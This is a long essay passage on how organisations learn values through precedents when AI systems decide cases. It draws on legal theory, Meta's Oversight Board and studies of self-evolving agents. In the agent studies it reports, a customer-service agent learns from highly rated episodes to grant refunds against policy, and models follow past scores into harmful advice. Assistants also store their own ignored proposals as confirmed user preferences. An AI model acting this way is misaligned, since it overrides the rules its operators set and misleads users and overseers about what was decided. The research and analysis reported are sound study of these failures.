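An organisation could try to write better principles instead of collecting cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) draws on a debate between the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein about whether principles or cases should guide judges. Dworkin held that a decision must fit earlier ones and show the law in its best moral light, so judges need principles such as justice and fairness. Sunstein considers abstract principles a poor basis for legal reasoning and centres it on comparing concrete cases. He calls it an "incompletely theorized agreement" when people accept an outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it.

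Three of the utility's managers might agree, for different reasons, to take no action against the widow for three months. One thinks decency requires it, another expects any repayment plan to fail until her income is settled, and the third is worried about the regulator. If they first had to agree on a general principle of hardship, they could argue for months before deciding her case.

Their disagreement returns with the customer whose brother died. The manager who cares about decency would probably give her three months too, while the one who was thinking about income sees no reason to wait. Agreeing on one case therefore postpones part of the dispute, which is useful because some later cases may never arise. But the record should list each manager's reason separately. If the company merges them into one vague sentence, officers won't be able to tell which later customers the ruling was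 meant to cover.

Caputo, who now works with the researchers behind both methods, also argues for using cases, because a model told only to be "fair" applies whatever it learned about that word in training. Examples chosen by the organisation make the word's meaning more specific, which should make the model's decisions easier to predict.

### Who decides which cases are alike

The main objection to precedents is that deciding whether two cases are similar is itself a value judgment. Caputo recounts an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a father shows his son how to behave in church by taking off his hat as he enters. The boy can't tell from the action alone which features of it to copy, such as whether it matters which hand his father used.

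The widow's file has the same problem. Nothing in the text shows that her husband's contribution to the bills matters more than her ten missed calls. Software that compares whole files might retrieve the file of a customer with a similar payment history but no bereavement. An officer who wants to disconnect someone could also mark only the harsh precedents as applicable, then say she merely followed them.

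It helps to record which facts mattered in each ruling and why. The company then makes the value judgment openly, where colleagues can dispute it, and later officers face a narrower question, for example whether the person who died had paid the bills. Hiding past outcomes until an officer has chosen her precedents would make it harder for her to choose them for their results. Chen and Zhang's model, by contrast, received each case's outcome before assessing its relevance.

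The results from human participants are somewhat reassuring. In four of the five groups, the precedents they selected did better than their free verdicts when measured against the written rules. This suggests that they weren't just picking cases to justify a verdict, although the reported tests compare each method only with the rules, not with the other method.

The objection still has force, because no one can explain from cases alone why lost income should matter. Dworkin's answer to the hat example was that the practice makes sense only in light of courtesy, the value it serves. On that view, the utility needs principles to interpret its precedents. Chen and Zhang likewise see rules and cases as complementary.

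### When an early ruling binds too much

Precedents also give the earliest cases a great deal of influence. In the earlier example, six officers favoured suspending collection and four favoured immediately offering a repayment plan. If a randomly chosen officer decides each case, about 40% of bereaved customers get the minority's answer. If the first officer's ruling binds all later cases, there is a 40% chance that every customer gets that answer. Customers are then treated equally, but each is still just as likely to get the minority's answer. Having three officers decide the first case by majority vote would lower that chance only to about 35%.

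Distinguishing a new case from an early ruling is the mildest way to limit that ruling. The officer who gave one month to the customer whose brother had died left the widow's precedent intact. But officers who dislike a ruling may distinguish new cases from it on trivial grounds until it applies to nobody, without anyone admitting that the policy has changed.

Overruling is more honest when the ruling itself was wrong. Caputo notes that the US Supreme Court called following precedent a "norm but not an inexorable command" when it overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. The dissenting judges accused the majority of abandoning the principle of following precedent. Organisations face a similar tension, since customers and staff rely on earlier rulings. At the utility, only the head of customer welfare should be able to overrule a precedent, and she should give reasons. The system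 should also log which precedent it followed in each case. Otherwise the company can't find the customers affected by a bad ruling, which the system may have applied many times before anyone objected.

An expiry date makes somebody reconsider a ruling even if nobody complains. If the widow's precedent lapses after twelve months, the next bereavement goes back to an officer unless the head of customer welfare has renewed it. This adds a few reviews, and renewal can become a formality if she never looks at what happened to the customers.

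Recorded dissent can show that a precedent is still contested. Suppose twenty customers receive a three-month suspension under the same precedent, and in eight of those cases the officer notes that she followed the precedent but disagreed with it. Without those notes, the rulings would look unanimous, and a system trained on the outcomes alone would be highly confident.

The utility could also give a single ruling less weight. Caputo mentions *jurisprudence constante*, a doctrine in some civil-law systems under which precedents become binding only after a long series of similar decisions. The utility might require five consistent rulings by different officers before its system follows them automatically. Until then, bereaved customers would be treated less consistently, but one officer's view would no longer decide later cases by accident.

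### How Vigil revises what it has learned

Chen and Zhang's experiment used a fixed collection of past cases. More recent studies examine agents that add to and change their own collections. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an agent that ByteDance uses for customer support on its cloud platform. Vigil joins a support chat after a human analyst has taken over, and answers questions that the analyst hasn't yet reached.

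If Vigil can't answer a question and the analyst does, Vigil stores the question with the analyst's solution. It also stores its own answer if someone clicks "Accept". If nobody clicks, a language model processes the rest of the chat. It deletes the stored knowledge behind the answer if the answer was completely wrong, revises that knowledge if the analyst's answer differed only slightly, and keeps it if the analyst agreed or nobody discussed the topic further.

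A case from July 2025 shows how a revision works. A customer couldn't upload a file, and Vigil learned from the chat that changing the filename's encoding would fix this. When another customer reported the same error, Vigil suggested the same fix, but the customer didn't accept it. That customer was using a version of a software kit with a known bug. Vigil then added this condition to its entry to distinguish the two cases.

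Between March 2025 and mid-January 2026, Vigil processed 131,433 support sessions, collected 272,325 pieces of knowledge and sent 136,234 answers. Liu and colleagues tested its accuracy on 300 sessions, with a language model as the judge. With the model that ByteDance uses in practice, 59.1% of the answers were correct. Accuracy fell to 40.9% without the step that reviews old answers and to 15.4% without any self-improvement. Revising and deleting entries therefore helped considerably, but about four in ten answers were still wrong, which is easier to tolerate when an analyst is already in the chat.

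Vigil's corrections depend on someone noticing a bad answer. This is reasonable for technical problems, because the upload keeps failing and the customer complains. A wrong value judgment often goes unnoticed. If the utility's system offered the widow a repayment plan too soon, she might accept it and skip meals to pay, and under Vigil's rules her silence would count in favour of the advice.

Liu and colleagues kept unchallenged answers because people under pressure often forget to click "Accept", and an early version that relied on clicks discarded useful knowledge. They also instruct Vigil to leave "complex subjective decision-making" to people. An organisation that copied Vigil's learning rules without this restriction would be using them on questions they weren't designed for.

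Expiry dates would help even with technical knowledge. In June 2025, engineers used a temporary workaround for a hardware failure while they prepared a permanent fix, which they expected within a day. Vigil learned the workaround and gave it to another customer the same day, before an analyst stepped in. This was useful, but under the learning rules such an entry can remain until someone contradicts an answer based on it.

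### An agent that learned to give refunds

Vigil learns mainly from what analysts say. An agent can also learn from scores, but with worse results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated customer-service agent a memory of its past actions and their ratings. For each new request, the agent retrieved similar episodes and used them to decide what to do.

Refunds please customers whether or not the company's policy allows them, so episodes that end in a refund tend to have high ratings. The agent reads these episodes, treats refunds as the action that works, and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The ratings lead the agent to depart from the refund policy, even though nobody has changed the policy or retrained the model.

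The researchers followed one such agent, based on the model Qwen2.5-72B, through 100 simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. In the logs, they found that it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Ten test requests are too few to establish the exact timing, but judging by the logs, a single highly rated mistake can be enough to cause such a decline.

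The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and ratings. In more than 60% of them, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before over one that served the user or the company. In a medical example, the agent told someone with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths, because reassurance had earned good ratings. Without these histories, none of the models made such choices. Since the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real companies.

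A debt-collection system could develop the opposite bias. If the utility scored each episode by the money recovered within 30 days, final warnings to bereaved customers might score highest, because frightened people pay quickly. The system would then learn to send more of them, though no welfare officer had approved this.

Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of every change an agent makes to itself and a way to restore an earlier version. Restoring the memory from round 50 would remove the bad refund, but also anything useful the agent had learned since.

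### A suggestion that became an instruction

An agent can mistake its own proposal for a person's decision. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied personal assistants, but an assistant for staff could fail in the same way. In one of their examples, an assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the conversation and ignores the proposal in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it only if she agreed, and otherwise ask her.

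The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind into simulated histories of 18 conversations each. An agent passed a pair of tests only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. Across four models and four memory systems, the best combination passed 23% of the pairs. When the models had the complete history instead of a memory system, the best result was 14%.

When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept an ignored proposal in memory, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. If an agent retrieves such an entry in a later conversation, it looks like the user's own preference, with no sign that the agent invented it.

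Suppose the utility's system adds a note to a customer's file: "I suggest treating a debt as ordinary when the person who died lived outside the household." The officer decides that customer's case but doesn't reply to the suggestion. If the system stores the suggestion as company policy, the next customer who loses a brother who lived elsewhere gets no pause, and her file never reaches the officer.

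As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a separate ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation proves it. The agent has to check the ledger before any consequential action. With the complete history available, the ledger raised the pass rate from 6% to 56% for one model and from 13% to 49% for another, but the agents still failed about half the pairs. Real conversations may be harder, because people often accept a proposal without saying so.

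### Which lessons should count as precedents

When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently, the rate of bad choices in their test cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Chen and Zhang, by contrast, found that precedents helped most when they were binding. But their precedents were a community's own decisions and ratings, while the misleading memories in Shao and colleagues' tests recorded which actions had earned a good score. It makes sense to bind a system to a community's judgments but not to a record of what scored well.

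The utility's memory should therefore label each lesson by its source, and the label should determine what the system may do with it.

| Source | Example | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff decided it | The head of customer welfare approved three months without collection | Follow it in cases that match on the facts that mattered |
| It scored well | Customers paid sooner after a final warning | Show it to staff as evidence |
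| Nobody contradicted it | An officer ignored the system's suggestion about deaths outside the household | Ask an officer to decide |

Automation bias makes these labels harder to apply. If a hurried officer simply approves a disconnection that the system recommended, the record shows the system's own suggestion as a human ruling. Once that ruling becomes a precedent, the system will cite it as the officer's decision the next time it makes the same recommendation. The utility can reduce this risk by accepting as precedents only rulings that officers wrote down, with reasons, before they saw the recommendation.

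## Meta's image banks: one mistaken ruling repeated automatically

Meta stores rulings by its staff and applies them automatically to later posts on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2022 this system removed a cartoon that broke none of the company's rules. A user in Colombia had posted it as a comment sixteen months earlier, during protests over a police killing. The cartoon resembled the national police crest, but it showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating someone on the ground. Its text added "Baton and Kick" to the force's name. Only three people had viewed the comment, and nobody had reported it.

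The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reconstructs what happened. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions, and its 21 members are all human rights experts. According to its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board examines the design of Meta's automated systems as well as individual posts.

### How an image enters a bank

Meta calls its stores of rulings Media Matching Service banks. When reviewers find an image that belongs in one, software converts it into a string of data called a hash and adds the hash to a bank for a particular policy, or part of a policy. The cartoon went into a bank for criminal organisations. If another image matches the hash, the software deletes the post, adds a warning screen, or leaves the post alone because reviewers have banked the image as harmless, depending on the action Meta has chosen for that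 bank. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also scan older posts, which is presumably why Meta removed a comment after sixteen months.

A bank entry is a precedent that records the outcome without the reasons for it. An image's hash alone also can't show whether someone posted the image to praise violence or condemn it.

Under the policy on criminal organisations, two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank. This works well against careless mistakes. If each reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmless images, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly approve one harmless image in 400. But reviewers who share the same training and time pressure may misread an image the same way. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the rate rises to one in 40. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had entered the cartoon by mistake, and the Board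 didn't explain in its decision how the image got past a second one.

### Why 210 successful appeals changed nothing

The Colombian user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but cited its policy on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

Other people had also posted the image and had it removed. In total, 215 users appealed, and 210 succeeded because reviewers decided that the cartoon broke no rule. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing every copy. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and the process had no step for correcting the stored ruling when many appeals succeeded.

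A successful appeal did not restore other users' posts. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the system. If one user in twenty appealed, for example, Meta would have removed 4,300 posts, and 4,090 would have stayed down after the appeals. Some removals also led to strikes or limits on the user's account. Meta reversed the remaining removals and these penalties only after the Board selected the case.

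Meta had a system for detecting such errors. Around the time it removed the Colombian user's comment, the number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to an engineering team. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image and taken it out of the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for deciding if the cartoon broke the rules. Meta said that some delay was normal but didn't say when it would have acted.

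If the first few appeals against an entry all succeed, that should be enough to raise suspicion. Suppose 20% of appeals succeed when an image belongs in the bank. The chance that the first five all succeed is 0.2 to the power of five, or about one in 3,000. After those five, Meta could have suspended the entry and asked someone to look at it again.

The Board probably learned of the mistake only because one of the appeals failed. Users have little reason to take a case further once Meta has restored their posts. If all 215 appeals had succeeded, the cartoon might have stayed in the bank much longer.

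### Images on which reviewers disagree

The cartoon was an easy case. Meta agreed that it broke no rule, and the Board did not blame unclear policies for the mistake. The same safeguards would be weaker for a value-laden edge case, such as a drawing that six in ten reviewers think glorifies violence and the other four think condemns it.

Two randomly chosen reviewers would both vote to bank this drawing 36% of the time. The drawing only has to enter the bank once, and if five different pairs of reviewers each saw a copy, the chance that at least one pair would bank it is 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%.

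Appeals wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. About 40% would succeed, rather than 98%, so an alert designed to catch obvious mistakes might not go off. An organisation needs to treat a middling success rate as a warning too, because it may mean that staff disagree about the rule.

### What the Board recommended and what Meta did

The Board made three recommendations and said how it would judge whether Meta had carried out each one. Meta responded in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

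| Recommendation | The Board's test | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess banked images that attract many appeals and many successful ones | Meta tells the Board which rates trigger a review, and confirms publicly that all banks of violating content have this mechanism | Accepted in part, with gradual introduction bank by bank |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image and removing it | Meta gives the Board its target and a year of data on progress | Separate standards for each bank, which Meta would aim to share with the Board |
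| Publish error rates for each policy | The figures appear in Meta's regular enforcement report | Refused |

The most useful measure in the response is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, provided that these are a reasonable share of the total. Staff can then review the image again and remove it from the bank, a step that was missing in the cartoon case. The pause also prevents further removals while staff decide. However, a harmful image may circulate during that time, so a bank of child abuse images would need a different default from a bank that often catches political cartoons.

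Meta also described a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals data to find patterns in what causes wrongful removals. Another tool would help staff tell whether the matching software or the reviewer who banked the image was at fault. For some established banks, staff already identified entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours. A check that quick could have caught the cartoon weeks earlier, if someone with authority over the policy had then reviewed it.

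When Meta last updated the page, in June 2023, it was still in the early stages of testing and introducing the hygiene sweep, and it expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker. The page doesn't give the appeal rates that trigger a review or confirm that every bank has the mechanism, so it doesn't meet the Board's test for the first recommendation. For the second, it includes a commitment but no data on progress.

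Meta refused the third recommendation, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse readers. Later steps may correct earlier errors, it said, so the banks' error rates would not show how accurate the whole system was. This is true in general, but in the cartoon case the later step was an appeal, which corrected the error only for users who appealed successfully. A simple error rate would also count a mistaken entry that matched no posts the same as one that removed thousands. The Board had anticipated this problem and also asked Meta to publish how much content the mistakes affected.

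The utility could apply the same idea to its bereavement rulings. If officers reverse three automatic decisions that rest on one precedent, the system could stop following that precedent and send it to the head of customer welfare. She would then review the ruling as well as the three customers' files.

### The Board as a second, slower precedent loop

Meta's image banks immediately turn a ruling into an automatic rule, while the Oversight Board turns rulings into precedents more slowly. After appealing to Meta, users can ask the Board to review a decision, and the Board selects some of these cases. A five-member panel prepares each of the Board's decisions, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. Social Media Today reports that a committee also chooses some cases for summary decisions, in the hope that their lessons will help Meta avoid repeating its mistakes.

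The decision binds Meta on the post in question. Meta must also assess whether it can feasibly apply the decision to identical content "with parallel context". This test is more careful than matching hashes, because it allows for the same image meaning different things in two posts. It also leaves Meta considerable discretion over which contexts are parallel.

The Board also builds on its own rulings. In the cartoon case, it cited a 2021 decision about protests in Colombia, which had stressed the public interest in criticism of a government accused of human rights abuses. Finally, the Board can make policy recommendations, which Meta must respond to but doesn't have to follow.

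This process uncovered facts that 215 individual appeals had not. The Board asked Meta 26 questions, and the answers revealed the two-reviewer rule, the unheeded alert and the lack of accuracy figures for each policy. The Board then published its reasons, so outsiders can dispute them. However, its binding power made no difference to the cartoon. The Board's choice of the case had prompted Meta to restore the post before the decision, so Meta said that no further action was necessary.

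That kind of help can reach only a few users, and it arrives late. The cartoon decision came eight months after Meta removed the comment, which is a long time for speech about current events. The Board also can't estimate how often Meta makes mistakes, because it picks cases for their importance and not at random. It can require Meta to correct one post but can only ask it to correct the system, and Meta's staff have to find the other posts with the same problem.

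Legal scholars disagree about how much this limits the Board. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* compares it to an international human rights tribunal and argues that design features its critics dislike help it develop norms and expand its authority. On this view, a few well-reasoned decisions could matter a great deal. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* also credits the Board with prompting reforms at Meta, but criticises it for unreasoned rulings and formalistic measures of its impact. The cartoon recommendations are open to the criticism about measuring impact, because Meta could satisfy the first of them by disclosing a trigger and confirming that it was active everywhere, even if staff ignored the resulting alerts as they had before.

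### Language models take over more moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years to find and remove severe violations such as scams and illegal content. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that Meta planned to rely less on outside companies for human moderators. According to OnMSFT, people would still be involved, especially in high-risk decisions such as account appeals and legal reports. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy systems it had been testing.

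In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, thought the plan could reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. A language model can read the words around an image, so it might have recognised the cartoon as criticism of the police, which a hash cannot do. Automation also spares people from looking at disturbing material all day.

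But a language model's mistaken interpretation could spread further than a mistaken bank entry, which affects only matching images. A model that misinterprets satire about the police could remove many different cartoons, jokes and written posts. Meta's circuit breaker works on clusters of banked content, so it might not group the appeals against these removals, even if nearly all of them succeeded. Someone would first have to notice that the posts raised the same question.

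### A video that no reviewer saw

The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, a decision of September 2026, shows how a contested case can miss human review. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video that falsely showed a Labour councillor in Scotland welcoming refugees even if they committed rape. The councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise the post for human review. Both then appealed, and the video stayed up without any reviewer having seen it.

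When the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video broke no rule and did not need a label saying AI had made it. The company read the statement as an allegation about some refugees. A majority of the Board read it as an accusation against refugees as a group and therefore considered it hate speech. They ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views and that political speech deserved more protection.

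Board members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority wanted a "High Risk" label, one minority wanted a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation. These experts had the same video and written policies, so more facts would probably not have settled the dispute. The video was a value-laden edge case, and Meta's systems left it up without sending it to anyone.

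Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, writes that the Board also wants Meta to prioritise AI-generated content that users report. This would bring more such videos to reviewers, if Meta has enough reviewers.

In October the Oversight Board turned to the new systems. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research for a report that will offer guidance to the whole industry, but does not yet set out principles. The Board asks the public how companies should route posts, escalate them to people and test their systems. It also warns that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are all common in political satire. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, which should help it ask better questions than most outsiders could.

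### Employees' claims and Meta's reply

In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change was going badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV, one employee said that Meta was letting go of both lower-paid contractors and full-time staff who handled the more complex cases. An employee also said it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could help with a nuanced case.

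The employees were anonymous, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may take a bleak view of the replacement. The accounts of their claims give no error rates. But Meta doesn't address the staff cuts in the statement Harrison Dupré quotes. It says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

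Both sides could be right. Contested cases are probably a small share of all moderation decisions, so a system can handle them much worse and still have a better average. Suppose human reviewers and an AI system each decide the same 10,000 cases:

| Type of case | Number | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,800 | 340 | 248 |
| Contested | 200 | 60 | 100 |
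| All | 10,000 | 400 | 348 |

In an invented example, the AI system makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but its error rate on contested cases rises from 30% to 50%. The real system may well be better at contested cases too, but the overall average can't show whether it is. The average could also hide poor performance in a language that few users speak.

Mistakes are hard to count in contested cases because a test needs a correct answer to compare with. If Meta had included the councillor's video in a test before September, it would have counted leaving the video up as correct under its own reading of the policy. After the Board's decision, the same action would count as a mistake. The figure for additional violations has the same weakness, because if the test treats borderline posts as violations, a system that removes more of them will seem to find more violations.

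A count of mistaken decisions also doesn't show how many people each one affects. The reviewers' decision to add the Colombian cartoon to Meta's image bank counts as one mistake, but it led to the removal of at least 215 posts.

Meta could answer much of this by reporting results separately for posts on which trained reviewers disagree, and by publishing how many reports and appeals a person reads. These figures would make it easier to assess Meta's assurance that users can appeal. The councillor appealed, but no reviewer looked at her case. The 210 users who posted the cartoon and won their appeals did not change the ruling that had removed their posts.

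## Whether an organisation goes on learning its values

Organisational value learning is the process by which an organisation refines and revises its values through the cases it decides. Once somebody looked at the entry again, Meta agreed that banking the Colombian cartoon was a mistake. It is harder for an organisation to notice that a ruling which was reasonable at the time no longer matches what its staff think. Suppose the utility's head of customer welfare approves three months without collection after a death, and two years later most of her officers believe six months would be right. If software decides nearly all the cases, the officers may never get an occasion to say that they have changed their minds.

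### March's model of a shared code

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), a much-cited paper in organisation theory, uses a simulation to show how agreement can stop an organisation from learning. The simulated members learn from a shared "code", while the code also changes to match the members. The code stands for an organisation's procedures, norms and rules. At the utility, it would include the written policy, the stored precedents and the software that applies them.

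Reality in the model is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The code starts with no opinions at all. Two things then happen in every period:

- Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs, the member adopts the code's opinion with probability p1. March calls this socialisation.
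- The code changes to match the members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If k more of these members disagree with the code on a fact than agree with it, the code keeps its opinion with probability (1 − p2)^k. With p2 = 0.5 and k = 3, that is 0.125, so the code changes seven times in eight.

Nobody in the model observes reality directly. The organisation improves its code by copying the beliefs of better-informed members, including their mistakes, and members improve their own beliefs by copying the code. Everyone gradually comes to hold the same beliefs, some of which may be false. If membership and reality stay fixed, those beliefs then stop changing.

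March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning rates. Fast socialisation produced less accurate final beliefs than slow socialisation. Members gain at first by adopting the code, which is more accurate than the average member. But the code can be updated only from members who disagree with it, and fast socialisation removes the disagreement before the code has incorporated what those members know. Beliefs were most accurate when members adopted the code slowly and the code adapted to them quickly.

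Suppose a new officer at the utility thinks losing a brother deserves the same pause as losing a husband. If her manager corrects her rulings from the first week, she will soon decide like everyone else. But if she can record her own view for a year, the head of customer welfare has time to consider whether she is right.

In March's model, a group that mixed fast and slow learners did better than one whose members all learned at the mixed group's average rate. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit. March notes that individuals have no obvious incentive to learn slowly when those around them learn fast.

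### Adding machines that learn

Sturm's *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023) summarises simulations, published in 2021, in which he and seven co-authors added machine-learning systems to March's model. Zhang's *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning* (2023) explains that these systems take in knowledge from people, learn independently and continually add the results to the organisation's shared knowledge. People can also adjust the systems, which the researchers call reconfiguration.

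The first finding is that systems with a high initial capacity to learn reduced the need for people to explore, that is, to search for new ideas rather than exploit existing ones by using and refining them. Staff could then adopt the shared code at the pace they preferred, because the machines supplied some of the variety that slow learners supply in March's model.

The second finding is that human adjustment mostly helps, but its effect depends on how capable the system is at the start and on whether staff are themselves exploring.

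| System's initial capability | Staff mainly refine existing ideas | Staff explore new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adjustment helps, but each increase adds less | Adjustment helps, and each increase adds more |
| High | The effect of adjustment weakens as it increases | Moderate adjustment is best, and learning suffers beyond that |

One plausible reason for the result in the last cell is that staff who are still trying out ideas overwrite what a capable system already had right. Even so, Sturm concludes that organisations need at least a moderate amount of adjustment and should never take people completely "out of the loop". He also warns against leaving adjustments to the IT department, because making them requires a deep understanding of the problem. The utility's welfare officers therefore need a way to change how the system treats bereaved customers.

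The third finding concerns environments that keep changing, where the organisation learned well if people continued to explore and the beliefs of knowledgeable staff quickly became part of the shared code. Capable machines were more useful the faster the environment changed, and they reduced the need for drastic measures such as forced staff turnover. The machines also required a large initial investment.

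### Whether automation narrows what an organisation tries

*Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu, 2022) argues on theoretical grounds that organisations might learn less when machine learning replaces human decisions. People develop different ways of acting because they engage with their surroundings and think about the reasons for what they do, while machine learning relies on formal statistical analysis. Replacing people's decisions therefore risks leaving the organisation with fewer routines and less knowledge of why each one works. Both losses could worsen the "myopia of learning", the tendency to concentrate on what works here and now.

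*AI and Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian's shorter account for a general audience, gives the example of a business that receives 100 job applications. Software trained on past decisions can pick five candidates in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent one who doesn't fit its statistical model. He concedes that the research did not consider generative AI, which may absorb more human experience. The concern may still apply, though, because the language models' choices in the first kidney experiment varied much less than people's.

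The utility's ten officers disagree about whether to suspend collection from a bereaved customer or offer a repayment plan immediately. While officers decide these cases, some customers get each response, and the company can see how both groups of households manage. If a system suspends collection every time, the company learns nothing more about the repayment plan. But leaving the decision to officers means treating customers in identical circumstances differently, and few customers would accept that the company's learning justifies this. The utility could preserve the variety of judgements more fairly by asking several officers to rule on the same file and recording all their answers, although only one would take effect.

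The disagreement between the two groups depends largely on how the machine learns. The simulated systems learn independently and can contribute something new. Sturm himself warns that systems which only imitate past human behaviour and strongly reinforce it can hinder human exploration, until both people and machines stop improving. A debt-collection system trained on old rulings imitates in this way, so Balasubramanian and colleagues' concern fits it better than the simulations' more hopeful result.

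Even a productive exchange between people and machines can become less useful over time. Sturm observes that they help each other because they approach the same problem differently, and that they become more alike as each adopts the other's ideas.

### Learning without an answer key

March's model begins with "an external reality that is independent of beliefs about it", and the later simulations build on that model. Such a reality includes whether a customer will repay her debt, but it may not include whether three months is a decent time to leave a widow alone. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes, but they can't give the utility a list of those answers to score its officers against.

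This matters most at the step where the code copies the members who are more accurate than it is. On a question of value, an organisation can't check the facts to find out which members are more accurate, so it has to use a substitute such as seniority, persuasiveness or a low number of complaints. How closely an officer follows existing precedents would be a particularly bad substitute, because the organisation would then learn only from people who already agree with it.

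Conformity in March's model doesn't depend on an external truth. Members who adopt the code become alike whether or not it is right, and once they all agree, nobody is left to propose an alternative. March's result therefore supports the claim that rapid conformity removes opportunities to revise a value, but it can't show that the revisions would have been improvements.

Many value judgments depend partly on facts. The utility can find out whether a three-month pause leaves widows with debts they can't repay, and officers who know the answer may change their minds about the pause. The model applies more directly to these factual questions, provided the officers see what happens to the customers.

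### Staff see only the cases the system selects

Organisations often don't go on learning their values. The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome of a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers had long studied a similar problem. If doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they select for further testing, their estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives examples from other fields. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer learns how well a candidate performs only if it hires her.

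Child-welfare hotlines have the same problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) treats the outcome as known only for families that staff decide to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists hiring and content moderation as fields where researchers have found the problem.

With value-laden edge cases, the missing information is the staff's judgment, which the utility has only for the cases that its system escalated. Suppose the system escalates the file when a customer's husband dies, but confidently treats a customer whose husband has moved into a care home as an ordinary debtor. The officers might give her more time, but they never see her file, so the utility's records contain no ruling that contradicts the system's decision. If the utility retrains the system on those records and counts every unreviewed decision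 as correct, the system will become more confident about such customers and escalate even fewer of their files.

Statistical corrections need some information about the unseen cases. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to get definite estimates under two assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether the outcome is known doesn't depend on what it is. This fails if the decision-maker acted on information missing from the records, as a judge may do after seeing a defendant in court. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of selection. A strict escalation threshold violates overlap because cases above it have no chance of reaching staff.

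Another proposal is to supply some of the missing outcomes from decisions on which experts are consistent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) make it in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, where they explain that standard adjustments for biased samples often fail on selective labels, even if the records omit nothing relevant. The proposal is sensible if experts agree because the facts are plain. But past agreement is poor evidence about whether the utility's values have changed, because the officers who agreed then may now think differently.

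### Fewer ordinary cases to practise on

Automation can also weaken the judgment of the people who remain. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who rarely control a plant lose the skills they need when the automation fails. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of an existing skill through disuse. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but repeated delegation erodes the skill.

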